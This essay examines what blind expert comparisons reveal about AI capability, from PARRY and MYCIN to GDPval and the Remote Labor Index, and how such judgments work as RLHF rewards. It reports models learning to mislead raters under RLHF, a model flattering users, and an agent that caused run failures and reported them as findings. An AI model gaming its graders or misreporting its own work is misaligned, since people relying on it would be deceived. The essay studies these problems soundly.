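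Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by teletype, without knowing that one of the two was a program. In one pair of interviews, the patient said the Hell's Angels had put out a contract on the patient's life, while PARRY complained about people staring and crooked gambling at a racetrack. The researchers sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which was the computer. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...?* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) reports that 41 replied and 21 were right. The researchers also asked 100 members of a computing society, who might know better what a program could do, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right.

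Together that is 53 correct answers out of 108. Even if the answers are independent, the 90% interval runs from about 41% to 57%, too wide to pass an equivalence test with a margin of five points. *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought* (Colby and Hilf, 1973) reports a follow-up experiment that raises a more serious doubt. It used a version of PARRY that ignored the interviewer and gave its ready-made replies at random. Of 69 psychiatrists who compared this version with a patient, 34 identified it correctly. They did no better than their colleagues had done against the original PARRY, probably because an irrelevant answer can look like a symptom.

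Colby and Hilf asked another 400 psychiatrists to rate the patients and PARRY on twelve separate dimensions, and PARRY differed significantly from the patients on seven. The psychiatrists rated PARRY as more suspicious than the patients (4.33 against 2.87 on average) and worse at understanding the interviewer, but they rated the patients as more deluded (3.06 against 1.51). They rated the random version as more bizarre and more confused in its thinking than PARRY itself. So psychiatrists could see differences between the sources, but those asked to identify the computer apparently didn't know which differences pointed to a machine.

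Colby and Hilf concluded that asking experts to pick out the machine reveals little. They considered ratings of this kind more useful because they show what needs work, and wrote that "useful tests do not prove a model, they probe it". They had already conceded in 1972 that PARRY would fail if the judges were experts in both psychiatry and computing and interviewed it themselves.

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, mocked this way of validating a model in a 1974 letter to *Communications of the ACM*. He announced a program that simulated infantile autism by giving no response, which he said was exactly how an autistic patient would behave. It could run on a typewriter with no computer attached. The joke relied on a crude picture of autism, but it correctly showed that a source can match an easily produced behaviour without having anything else in common with the original.

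The capability argument is the inference that Weizenbaum was mocking, and it has two steps. The first is that if experts can't tell outputs apart, the outputs are equally good. The second is that if the outputs are equally good, their source has the ability an expert would have needed to produce them. The psychiatrists' ratings are evidence against the first step, and the random version and the silent typewriter are counterexamples to the second.

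### A test with expert questions

PARRY's role was easy to imitate because nobody expects a paranoid patient to answer every question sensibly. Edward Feigenbaum's *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003) proposed a much harder test, meant to measure the depth of a computer's reasoning rather than its small talk. The computer competes with a member of the US National Academies, and another member from the same field questions both without knowing which is which. This judge can set problems and ask for explanations or theories. The contest is held in three fields, for example astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology, and the computer succeeds if the judge in at least one of them can't reliably tell it from the human.

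This test removes PARRY's main advantages. The judge knows what a good answer looks like, chooses the questions and can follow up on anything vague. Passing a long examination of this kind would be good evidence that a computer has expertise in that field.

But the rule for success is too generous. Suppose each judge plays ten rounds and can identify the computer 75% of the time. With so few rounds, each judge has only about a one in four chance of a statistically significant result. The computer loses only if all three judges get one, and the chance of that is under 2%. So the computer would almost certainly win, even though every judge could usually identify it. Feigenbaum suggested playing several times to improve the statistics but didn't say how many.

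### The machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block argued in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) that even flawless answers to an interrogator's questions don't prove intelligence. Block imagined that people had written down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time the interrogator types something, a machine searches this list for a conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far, and types the next line. The machine would pass any one-hour test, but in Block's view all the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the list.

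Block was writing about intelligence, and his example is less decisive for capability. A patient who gets the right advice from a list is as well off as one who gets it from a thinking doctor, and within the hour the machine can give good advice. But it has no reply in the 61st minute, or when a patient asks about a drug newer than the list. Experts can handle cases that nobody prepared for, and a test can show whether a source can do the same only if the cases are new to that source.

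Modern benchmarks have a mild version of this problem. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Brand and Burnham of Epoch AI point out that about 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has since passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still to come. A model with web access can now look up what happened, but the professional who wrote the human version could not.

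Stuart Shieber, who compared the Turing test to an interactive proof, argues that Block's counterexample can be ruled out in practice because a list of all sensible conversations would be impossibly long. If the interrogator has only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, there are 10⁸¹ possible conversations after 27 turns, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). So a machine that fits in a building and survives this questioning must work out its answers from something far more compact than a list.

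A long, unpredictable conversation can rule out memorised answers because the interrogator could ask any of a huge number of questions. In most expert comparisons, raters read finished answers to a fixed set of questions. GDPval has 220 public tasks, few enough for a system to store an answer to each. This doesn't mean that any model passed by memorising answers, but a high score on those tasks can't rule it out.

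In his 1976 defence of the Turing test, James Moor argued that a pass is inductive evidence, rather than proof, that a machine thinks. It is much like our evidence that other people think, which also comes only from what they say and do. Later evidence could overturn the conclusion, for instance if someone opened the machine and found Block's list inside.

On this view, how much evidence a pass provides depends on how often a source without the ability would also pass. Suppose someone thinks a model has a 50% chance of having an expert's ability, and that a model with the ability would pass 90% of the time. A pass raises the probability that the model has the ability to 64% if a model without it would pass 50% of the time, and to 95% if a model without it would pass only 5% of the time.

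The random version of PARRY was a useful experiment because it couldn't hold a conversation, yet psychiatrists still couldn't pick it out. PARRY's success was therefore almost no evidence that PARRY could hold one. Studies of current models can include the same kind of control. GDPval has one by accident, because OpenAI's older GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons with professionals. Experts reject weak work on that benchmark, so a high score there is much better evidence of capability than PARRY's result was.

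### The same model at 84.9% and 6.3%

On both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, evaluators compare a model's work with a professional's, and a tie counts as a success. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons on GDPval, but human evaluators accepted its work on 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients on Upwork. They include product animations, architectural drawings, video games and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633, while the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files that the freelancer had. Human evaluators then compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.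 The agent's automation rate is the share of projects it completes to this standard.

The best score has risen quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The latest figure comes from Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, who cites Anthropic's published comparisons. They put Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%, so one model scored nearly twice as high as its closest rivals. (Fable 5's score had a complicated history. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had covered only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Their first figure was 16.1%, and it would have been 14.6% if the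 model had failed all the others.)

Part of the rise in scores is due to better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. The budget had also risen from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. The early scores may therefore have understated what the models could do, but nobody has published a test that separates the effect of these changes from that of better models.

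The evaluation also has weaknesses. Evaluators know which work is the freelancer's and treat it as the standard. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. As on GDPval, a second professional working only from the brief might do worse than the first. But these weaknesses can't account for most of a gap of nearly 80 points. In an analysis of failures by early agents, Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6%, incomplete work in 35.7%, and problems such as empty or corrupt files, which an unbiased evaluator would also reject, in 17.6%.

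### Why the scores differ

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared the two benchmarks with a third, APEX-Agents, which uses tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | mostly research and writing | finance, consulting and law | mostly visual media and audio |
| Where the tasks come from | experts devised them | experts devised them | freelancers had done them for clients |
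| Average time for a human | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Files the model gets | only what it needs | many irrelevant ones | only what it needs |
| Best score in February | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Length looks like an obvious explanation for the low scores on the Index, but later evidence points the other way. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers and found that the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. Current models can write code in minutes that would take a person hours, but still can't do some things that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. APEX-Agents also has the shortest tasks of the three benchmarks, and in February its best score was less than half of GDPval's. (Its creators had deliberately refined the tasks to make them harder, and it scores models against a rubric, so the percentages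 aren't directly comparable.)

The kind of work is a better explanation. In February, models were still much weaker at images, video and 3D design than at text, and the Index consists mainly of projects that people judge by looking or listening. The tools also caused some of the difficulty. Agents worked on Linux computers, which don't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they had to use less capable substitutes. A freelancer with the same restriction might have struggled too.

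We therefore can't conclude from the 6.3% that GPT-5.5 lacked the abilities it had shown on GDPval, since an excellent tax accountant would also fail to animate a pair of earbuds. But the gap does undermine the common claim that a model that succeeds on GDPval matches experts in 44 occupations. Those occupations include film editors and mechanical engineers, whose work overlaps with the Index's projects. A model can do well on the written tasks that represent an occupation in GDPval and still fail to produce the videos or 3D models that people in that occupation make.

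The tasks in both benchmarks are self-contained, which limits what either can show about a whole job, though it can't explain why GPT-5.5 did well on one and badly on the other. The model gets one complete set of instructions and delivers one result. It never has to find out what the client really wants, respond to criticism or learn how the company works. The Index also leaves out projects that require direct contact with clients. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even models with very high scores would change how people work more than replace them, with professionals spending more time delegating tasks and checking results.

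Grosz (2012), in *What Question Would Turing Pose Today?*, made a similar criticism of Turing's game, in which people use language only to win. To test language in real use, Grosz suggested having a system work with a human team on a substantial task over a long period. None of the three benchmarks tests this kind of collaboration.

For *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye tested six models on work done by Epoch AI's own staff, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and scored the results against the standards for a human employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average, but every piece of work would still have needed revision or gone back to its author. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those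 failures as a finding about the models, which someone who read only the finished report could easily have believed.

The newest models have not passed either. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a November test, including those two, met Epoch's standard for employees. But Epoch had earlier dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that removes tasks once models can do them understates how much of the job they can do.

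Even people very impressed by current models distinguish tasks from jobs. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. Mollick adds that this excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

### Too good to pass

A model can also fail an identification test because it is better than the experts. Feigenbaum noted that a computer far more intelligent than people would be easy to distinguish from an elite scientist, because it would offer correct theories and solutions that no human had reached. Turing knew that a machine's strengths could reveal that it was a machine. In his sample conversation, the machine takes about 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the answer wrong, as a person might.

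Robert French made a related argument in 1990 with a story about an island where the only flying things are seagulls. The islanders decide that anything they can't distinguish from a seagull on radar can fly. Helicopters, bats and bees all fly but fail this test. In French's view, the Turing test has the same flaw because it detects only intelligence shaped by human bodies and culture. His word-association questions could expose even a brilliant machine as non-human.

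Expert panels can mistake a difference in style for a lack of capability. If every doctor in a hospital uses the same abbreviations in their letters and a model writes the words out in full, raters will recognise the model's letters immediately. Those letters may still be just as good, or easier for patients to read.

In a 1995 paper, "Turing Test Considered Harmful", Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected to imitation as a research goal because a team that wants to pass has a reason to spend time imitating human weaknesses, such as slow arithmetic, instead of making the machine more useful. They later compared AI with aviation, which succeeded only after engineers stopped trying to copy birds. Expert systems, Feigenbaum's own field, support their objection. These systems had rivalled the best specialists at narrow tasks, and NATO's air operations centre had used one during the Bosnian campaign,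 but none could have passed Turing's test.

These objections don't apply to Moor's version of the argument, because Moor treated passing as evidence of thinking but didn't treat failing as evidence against it. They do apply to anyone who treats both results as evidence. For example, interrogators identified GPT-4.5 more easily when it wasn't using the persona of a slangy young person who knew internet culture, but the model was no less capable.

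Quality comparisons handle superior work better, since raters can prefer it. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index can also record that an agent's work is better than the freelancer's. But this works only if raters recognise that the work is better. An expert may mistake a correct but unfamiliar solution for an error, and this could happen more often as models get further ahead of their judges.

### A judge that style can't impress

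In some fields, people can establish a capability without relying on anyone's impression. Winning games shows that a chess program is strong, even if its moves look nothing like a grandmaster's. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and have a computer check that every step follows from the steps before it. Good layout and a confident tone do not affect the result. A random series of steps has practically no chance of proving a difficult theorem, even though random sentences fooled half of the psychiatrists.

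*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 9 November, reports that the company's AI formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Hinchcliffe, the system consisted of roughly 1,000 agents. The AI did not discover the proof, which Andrew Wiles completed in the 1990s. But a published proof leaves out many details that its readers can fill in, and a formal version has to include them all. Human mathematicians began a formalisation project in 2024 with funding for five years.

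No panel needs to judge whether the result resembles a mathematician's work. People still have to check that the formal statement matches Fermat's theorem and that nobody has added a convenient assumption, but this is a much smaller task than checking the proof itself.

A formal proof shows that the system could prove that theorem at least once, but not how often it would succeed with others. In most expert work, not knowing the success rate would be a serious problem. A model that writes one excellent discharge summary and nine bad ones is of little use to a doctor who can't quickly tell which is which. In formal mathematics, the checker rejects bad attempts automatically, so a system that succeeds once in a thousand tries can still be valuable to anyone with enough computing power to make that many attempts.

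The example also shows how specific a well-established capability can be. It is conclusive evidence that the system can turn a very long, difficult proof into a form a computer can check, but much weaker evidence that the system would choose interesting problems or supervise a doctoral student well, which are also parts of a mathematician's job.

### The claim that follows

Most expert work has no automatic checker, so a claim about capability has to include who judged the work and what they saw. In the Swedish newspaper study, a chatbot wrote replies to readers' letters that clinicians rated about as highly as the published ones. It answered six letters with access to twenty earlier columns, and people removed the bullet points from its replies. The clinicians saw only the letters and the replies.

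Writing advice that clinicians think is as good as a psychologist's is a real ability, and no program had it ten years earlier. Showing that the advice was in fact as good would require finding out what happened to people who followed it. Extending the claim to letters unlike the six in the study would require clinicians to write new ones, including some designed to cause trouble. A psychologist's ability also includes much that the study never tested, such as noticing that someone who writes in about poor sleep may be thinking of suicide, and asking about it.

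## What passing says about training a reward model

A developer could also use judgments like the Swedish clinicians' to train the next version of the chatbot, but training would change the answers that raters have to judge. The clinicians read answers from a chatbot that nobody had trained on their opinions. Training on their scores would favour whatever kinds of answer they scored highly, whether or not their reasons were good.

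### How comparisons become a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. Raters see two outputs for the same request and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a reward model to give each output a score, r, so that the scores predict the raters' choices.
3. The developer trains the language model to produce outputs with high scores.

The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

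P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the rule treats choices as a noisy reflection of each output's underlying strength. Only the difference between the two scores matters, and it equals ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who prefer A.

| Raters prefer the model's output | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
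| 53% | 0.12 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |

During training, every choice pulls the two scores apart in its own direction. If the scores start out equal, 50 votes for the model and 50 for the expert cancel out. With 53 votes against 47, the gap grows until the formula also gives 53%. (A tie counts as half a vote for each side, as in *RENEW* (2026).)

When judges prefer the model's work and the expert's equally often, these comparisons therefore give no reason to make the model's work more or less like the expert's. A 53% preference for one gives only a weak reason, and a panel needs about 2,200 independent judgments to distinguish it reliably from chance.

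An average win rate of 50% can hide strong preferences about individual outputs. Half the letters by the hypothetical Model A were excellent and half were useless, and raters agreed on which were which. A reward model could learn that difference, and training could then get rid of the useless letters. The signal disappears only if raters are also split on each pair. Developers can also ask raters to compare two outputs by the same model, without involving an expert's work. Training on preferences can therefore take a model beyond the experts, at least in the raters' opinion.

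Even a tiny gap in reward between two outputs can have a large effect on the trained model. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model's outputs. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of one output against another by e^(gap/β). If half of a model's letters use bullet points and raters prefer those 53% of the time, training raises the share with bullet points to 77% when β = 0.1 and to 99.8% when β = 0.02.

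### Using the outputs as examples

Parity better supports a simpler kind of training, in which a model learns to imitate good examples. If experts value a model's letters as much as a doctor's, a hospital could train a smaller, cheaper model on thousands of the first model's letters instead of paying doctors to write examples. The savings could be large, since GPT-5 did GDPval tasks for a tiny fraction of what a professional would have cost.

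A model trained by imitation also copies the flaws that raters missed or forgave. If trained on GPT-4 Turbo's discharge summaries from the UCSF study, for example, it would learn to omit twice as much as the physicians did. Grave errors would get into the training data too. If one output in 500 contains such an error, a training set of 10,000 outputs has about 20 of them, and a panel that reads 100 outputs before training will probably see none.

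### A reward for passing as an expert

A developer could instead reward a model directly for being mistaken for an expert. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces outputs such as images of faces and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real photographs. The first network is rewarded when the discriminator is wrong, and training alternates between the two. Two years later, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon applied the idea to actions, such as the movements of a simulated walking figure. In their method, generative adversarial imitation learning, the discriminator tries to tell the learner's actions from an expert's.

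As before, H(x) and M(x) are the probabilities that the expert and the model produce output x. If the two sources are equally common, the best possible discriminator gives x this probability of being the expert's:

D(x) = H(x) / (H(x) + M(x))

Once the model matches the expert exactly, D(x) is ½ for every output, and the model earns the same reward whatever it writes. Making some outputs more likely and others less likely leaves the average reward at ½, so the reward does not favour any change.

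This reward also penalises a model for being better than the expert. Suppose doctors leave the blood thinner out of 10% of letters to patients who take one, and a model always includes it. D, the estimated probability that an expert wrote the letter, is 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or 47%, for a letter that mentions the drug, and 0.1 / (0.1 + 0), or 100%, for a letter that leaves it out. The model would get a higher reward for leaving the drug out, and training would push it towards doing so in 10% of its letters.

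Developers can raise this ceiling by using better examples, such as letters that several doctors have checked. They can also have the trained model always give its most probable answer. Most doctors' letters mention the blood thinner, so the most probable letter does too. Choosing the most probable answer removes mistakes that a few experts make but keeps the ones that most of them share.

A human panel is a worse discriminator than a trained network, because it can be at chance overall and still favour particular outputs. Suppose raters attribute polite letters to doctors and blunt ones to the model, although both sources are equally polite. Their accuracy is 50%, but polite letters earn more reward, so the model's letters could become more polite than any doctor's. A discriminator network would then learn that extreme politeness is a sign of the model, but human raters might never notice.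 Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with its persona to be human 73% of the time, so a reward based on their verdicts would have been higher for GPT-4.5 than for the real people.

### What happens after training

A blind study measures how well raters judge the outputs of today's model, but a reward has to remain accurate for outputs that a model learns to produce because they score well.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an error so convincing that raters score it above every correct answer. A study of 100 answers has a 90% chance of including no such error. But if a developer generates 1,000 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a convincing error is 63%. RLHF also shifts a model towards high-scoring answers, but more gradually.

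Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in real people. They trained one small model to answer questions about stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on human judgments of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because raters in a pilot study had relied mainly on simple tests of their own.

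Thirty-five freelancers then judged the answers and ten students judged the programs, without knowing whether an output came from before or after the training. They had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. After the training, the models were right about as often as before, but raters approved their outputs more often.

| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after |
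|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students were just as careful with the programs written after training, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But those programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones could pass every test that a student wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's full tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed all of the student's tests.

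There is now reason to doubt these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the questions were never given the stories. The model that answered the questions was given only the beginning of each story, which in about 86–88% of cases was not enough to work out the answer. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could earn more reward only by making its answers sound right.

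Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories, a newer language model and prompts that asked for reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy was close to chance. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short too.

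The figures for the raters are still valid, since real people did approve more wrong answers. But they show what happens when the reward can't depend on the facts, and are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Some expert panels would provide this kind of reward. The Dutch clinicians who scored discharge summaries for correctness could not see the patients' records, so a model trained on their scores would have learned to write summaries that look correct, with no penalty for a plausible wrong date.

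Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval can encourage a model to mislead people, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users. The company attributed this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator, makes a similar complaint about AI graders in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His impression, which is not a measurement, is that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what such a grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

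### Do errors average out?

A common defence of imperfect ratings is that errors cancel out across many ratings. If each rater picks the better output 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of 101 raters is right about 98% of the time. A reward model doesn't need 101 raters per pair, because it can combine judgments of many similar pairs. Random errors shrink the reward gaps but don't change which output scores higher.

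This defence works for slips such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button, but it fails if raters tend to make the same mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. After 100 judgments, the estimated reward gap is about 0.85 in favour of the wrong answer, with a margin of error of 0.43. After 10,000 judgments, the gap is still 0.85 but the margin is 0.04, so the extra data make the wrong ranking more certain instead of correcting it.

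### Judging research proposals

The two kinds of error are especially hard to tell apart when nobody knows the right answer, as with proposals for research not yet done. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well people and models judge such proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

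Before the discussions, two researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. If their errors were independent, each could still have been right about 62% of the time, which would be enough for a large panel to work well. But averaging didn't help in the one test Baig and colleagues made of it. Strongly confident researchers agreed with others 59% of the time before discussion. Averaging their scores with a partner's gave 57% agreement, while discussion raised agreement among the strongly confident to 68%. Each figure comes from only 44 to 70 pairs, so the differences could be due to chance.

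The recorded discussions suggest why averaging might have limits. In 17% of the 129 disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and more raters would help with that. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work. In 21%, they weighed qualities such as importance and novelty differently. More raters would show which view was more common among researchers, but not whether the technique works.

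For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher's choice 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time, and the other 18 did not do significantly better than chance. The 60% is weak evidence of skill, because if all 19 models were guessing independently, the best would score about that well nearly half the time. But Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning, which would be surprising if it were only guessing. The gap between 60% and 77% may also overstate the difference between models and people, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague before giving their final scores and the models had not.

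The model judges also made a systematic mistake that would matter in training. Each proposal answered a question about AI safety, and judges were told not to focus on how well it answered. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations still relied on how well they answered it in 42% of cases. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. A model trained on these judges' preferences would probably learn to stick closely to the wording of the question, and collecting more judgments from them would not correct that.

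Baig and colleagues also compared AI proposals with paraphrased human ones, and raters preferred the AI's about half the time. This doesn't establish parity with professional researchers, because the raters also agreed with one another only about half the time and couldn't distinguish proposals developed through an elaborate process from ones the same model wrote without it. Baig and colleagues attribute these results mostly to noise, and a reward model trained on such choices would have almost nothing to learn from them.

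In a small trial in December 2025, two AI proposals went into a real selection round for a research fellowship without the selectors' knowledge. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. The selectors had no reason to look for AI proposals, so the trial did not test whether they could identify them. Still, a reward for passing as human would have given both proposals full marks, including the one that came last.

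### Better sources of reward

One remedy is to give raters a critic that points out possible faults. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used the same collection of stories as Wen and colleagues, but had two models argue for opposite answers. The models quoted passages from the story, and software checked the quotes against the text. Human judges who could not read the stories were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate, the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found with a single model.

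Critics won't help raters see faults that the critics also miss, such as the seven deletions that no AI reviewer noticed in the psychology papers. Training could then favour work that leaves out the same things.

Detailed rubrics can make ratings more consistent, but they aren't enough on their own. The researchers in *TASTE* had one and still agreed only 53% of the time at first. The raters in the study of motivational interviewing were far more consistent after practice and discussion. But their rubric gave no points for a simple "yeah", so training on it could teach a model to stop giving short replies altogether.

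In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on scores for the separate criteria in a rubric. It scored around 30% higher on HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, than a model trained on single overall scores. HealthBench is also scored by rubric, so the result is good evidence that such training raises rubric scores but weaker evidence that patients would get better advice.

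Training works much better when people can check the outcome. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled raters far less often. For programs, this meant passing all of a problem's tests, 34 on average, instead of only the two simplest. The two-test reward was also automatic and objective, so even an objective check can fail if it covers too little of what matters.

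Many outcomes take months or years to appear. In an earlier blind comparison by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts rated AI research ideas as more novel than human ones. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the team assigned ideas from both sources to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying them out. When other experts reviewed the results, scores had fallen much more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas now scored higher on many measures. A reward based on the original ratings would have encouraged ideas that looked better than they turned out to be.

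Some delayed measures mainly measure popularity. *TastyBench* tests how well models predict how quickly papers gain citations. They do badly, but its creators suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the research published in four fields up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers that researchers in those fields published in 2026. The agents fell well short, and were better at finding the directions a field would take than at working out the specific approaches. But the score has the same ceiling as a reward for passing as an expert, because it depends on how closely the proposals match what people did next, and an excellent idea that nobody else pursued would count against the agent.

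Experimental results don't impose this ceiling, because an idea that works counts in the agent's favour whether or not anyone else pursued it. A model could be good at predicting which experiments will work but poor at predicting which proposals researchers will like. Training it to agree with the researchers might then make its predictions about experiments worse.

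## What passing says about deployment

In 1979, infectious disease specialists rated a computer program's meningitis prescriptions higher than those of nine human prescribers, without knowing that any came from a computer, but nobody ever used the program in routine care.

MYCIN, a Stanford University program, chose drugs by applying rules that its developers had drawn from specialists' experience. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital. MYCIN recommended treatment from a written summary of each case, before the laboratory had identified the cause. Five Stanford faculty specialists, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists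 from other institutions then judged all the prescriptions, which were presented in a standard format. A prescription counted as acceptable if it matched the evaluator's own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 of 10 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5–62.5% | 0 or 1 of 10 each |
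| Postdoctoral fellow | 60% | 1 of 10 |
| Treating physicians | 57.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Resident | 45% | 1 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 of 10 |

MYCIN roughly matched the best faculty specialist, with 52 acceptable ratings to 50. The evaluators could tell good prescribing from bad, since they rejected most of the student's choices. But their approval was an imperfect guide to whether the drugs would work. The faculty member they rated lowest covered the infection in all ten cases, while the one they rated highest missed it once. They may have marked some prescriptions down for including unnecessary drugs. MYCIN also covered the infection in all ten cases, but a sample that small is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

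*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a later account by MYCIN's developers, gives "mundane reasons" for their decision not to introduce the system. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, many about laboratory results already on another Stanford computer. A session could take half an hour to an hour. The developers also doubted that doctors felt any need for advice on antibiotics. They stopped working on MYCIN in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its knowledge badly out of date, so its good result no longer applied to current practice.

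Their next program, ONCOCIN, advised on chemotherapy and replaced a form that cancer doctors already had to fill in. It took them five to seven minutes, and Stanford's oncology clinic began using it on a limited scale in 1981.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that raters often found language models' draft replies to patients as good as clinicians' replies or better. In live pilots, however, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use.

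### From a good score to the expert's job

An organisation that wants to put a model in an expert's place needs to establish at least five things that parity leaves open.

| What has to be true | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| The model gets the same inputs in use as in the study | A trial run on live cases as they arrive, including incomplete and misfiled ones |
| Its rare errors are tolerable | Inspection of thousands of outputs, or of cases where errors are likely, and the experts' error rate on the same cases |
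| The errors that its outputs share are tolerable | Outputs from many weeks and software versions, and work by several experts on the same cases |
| Someone is answerable for its mistakes | A written agreement that names who can stop the model and who pays for harm |
| Someone will notice when it fails | Tests with planted errors, and follow-up of what happened after the model's work went out |

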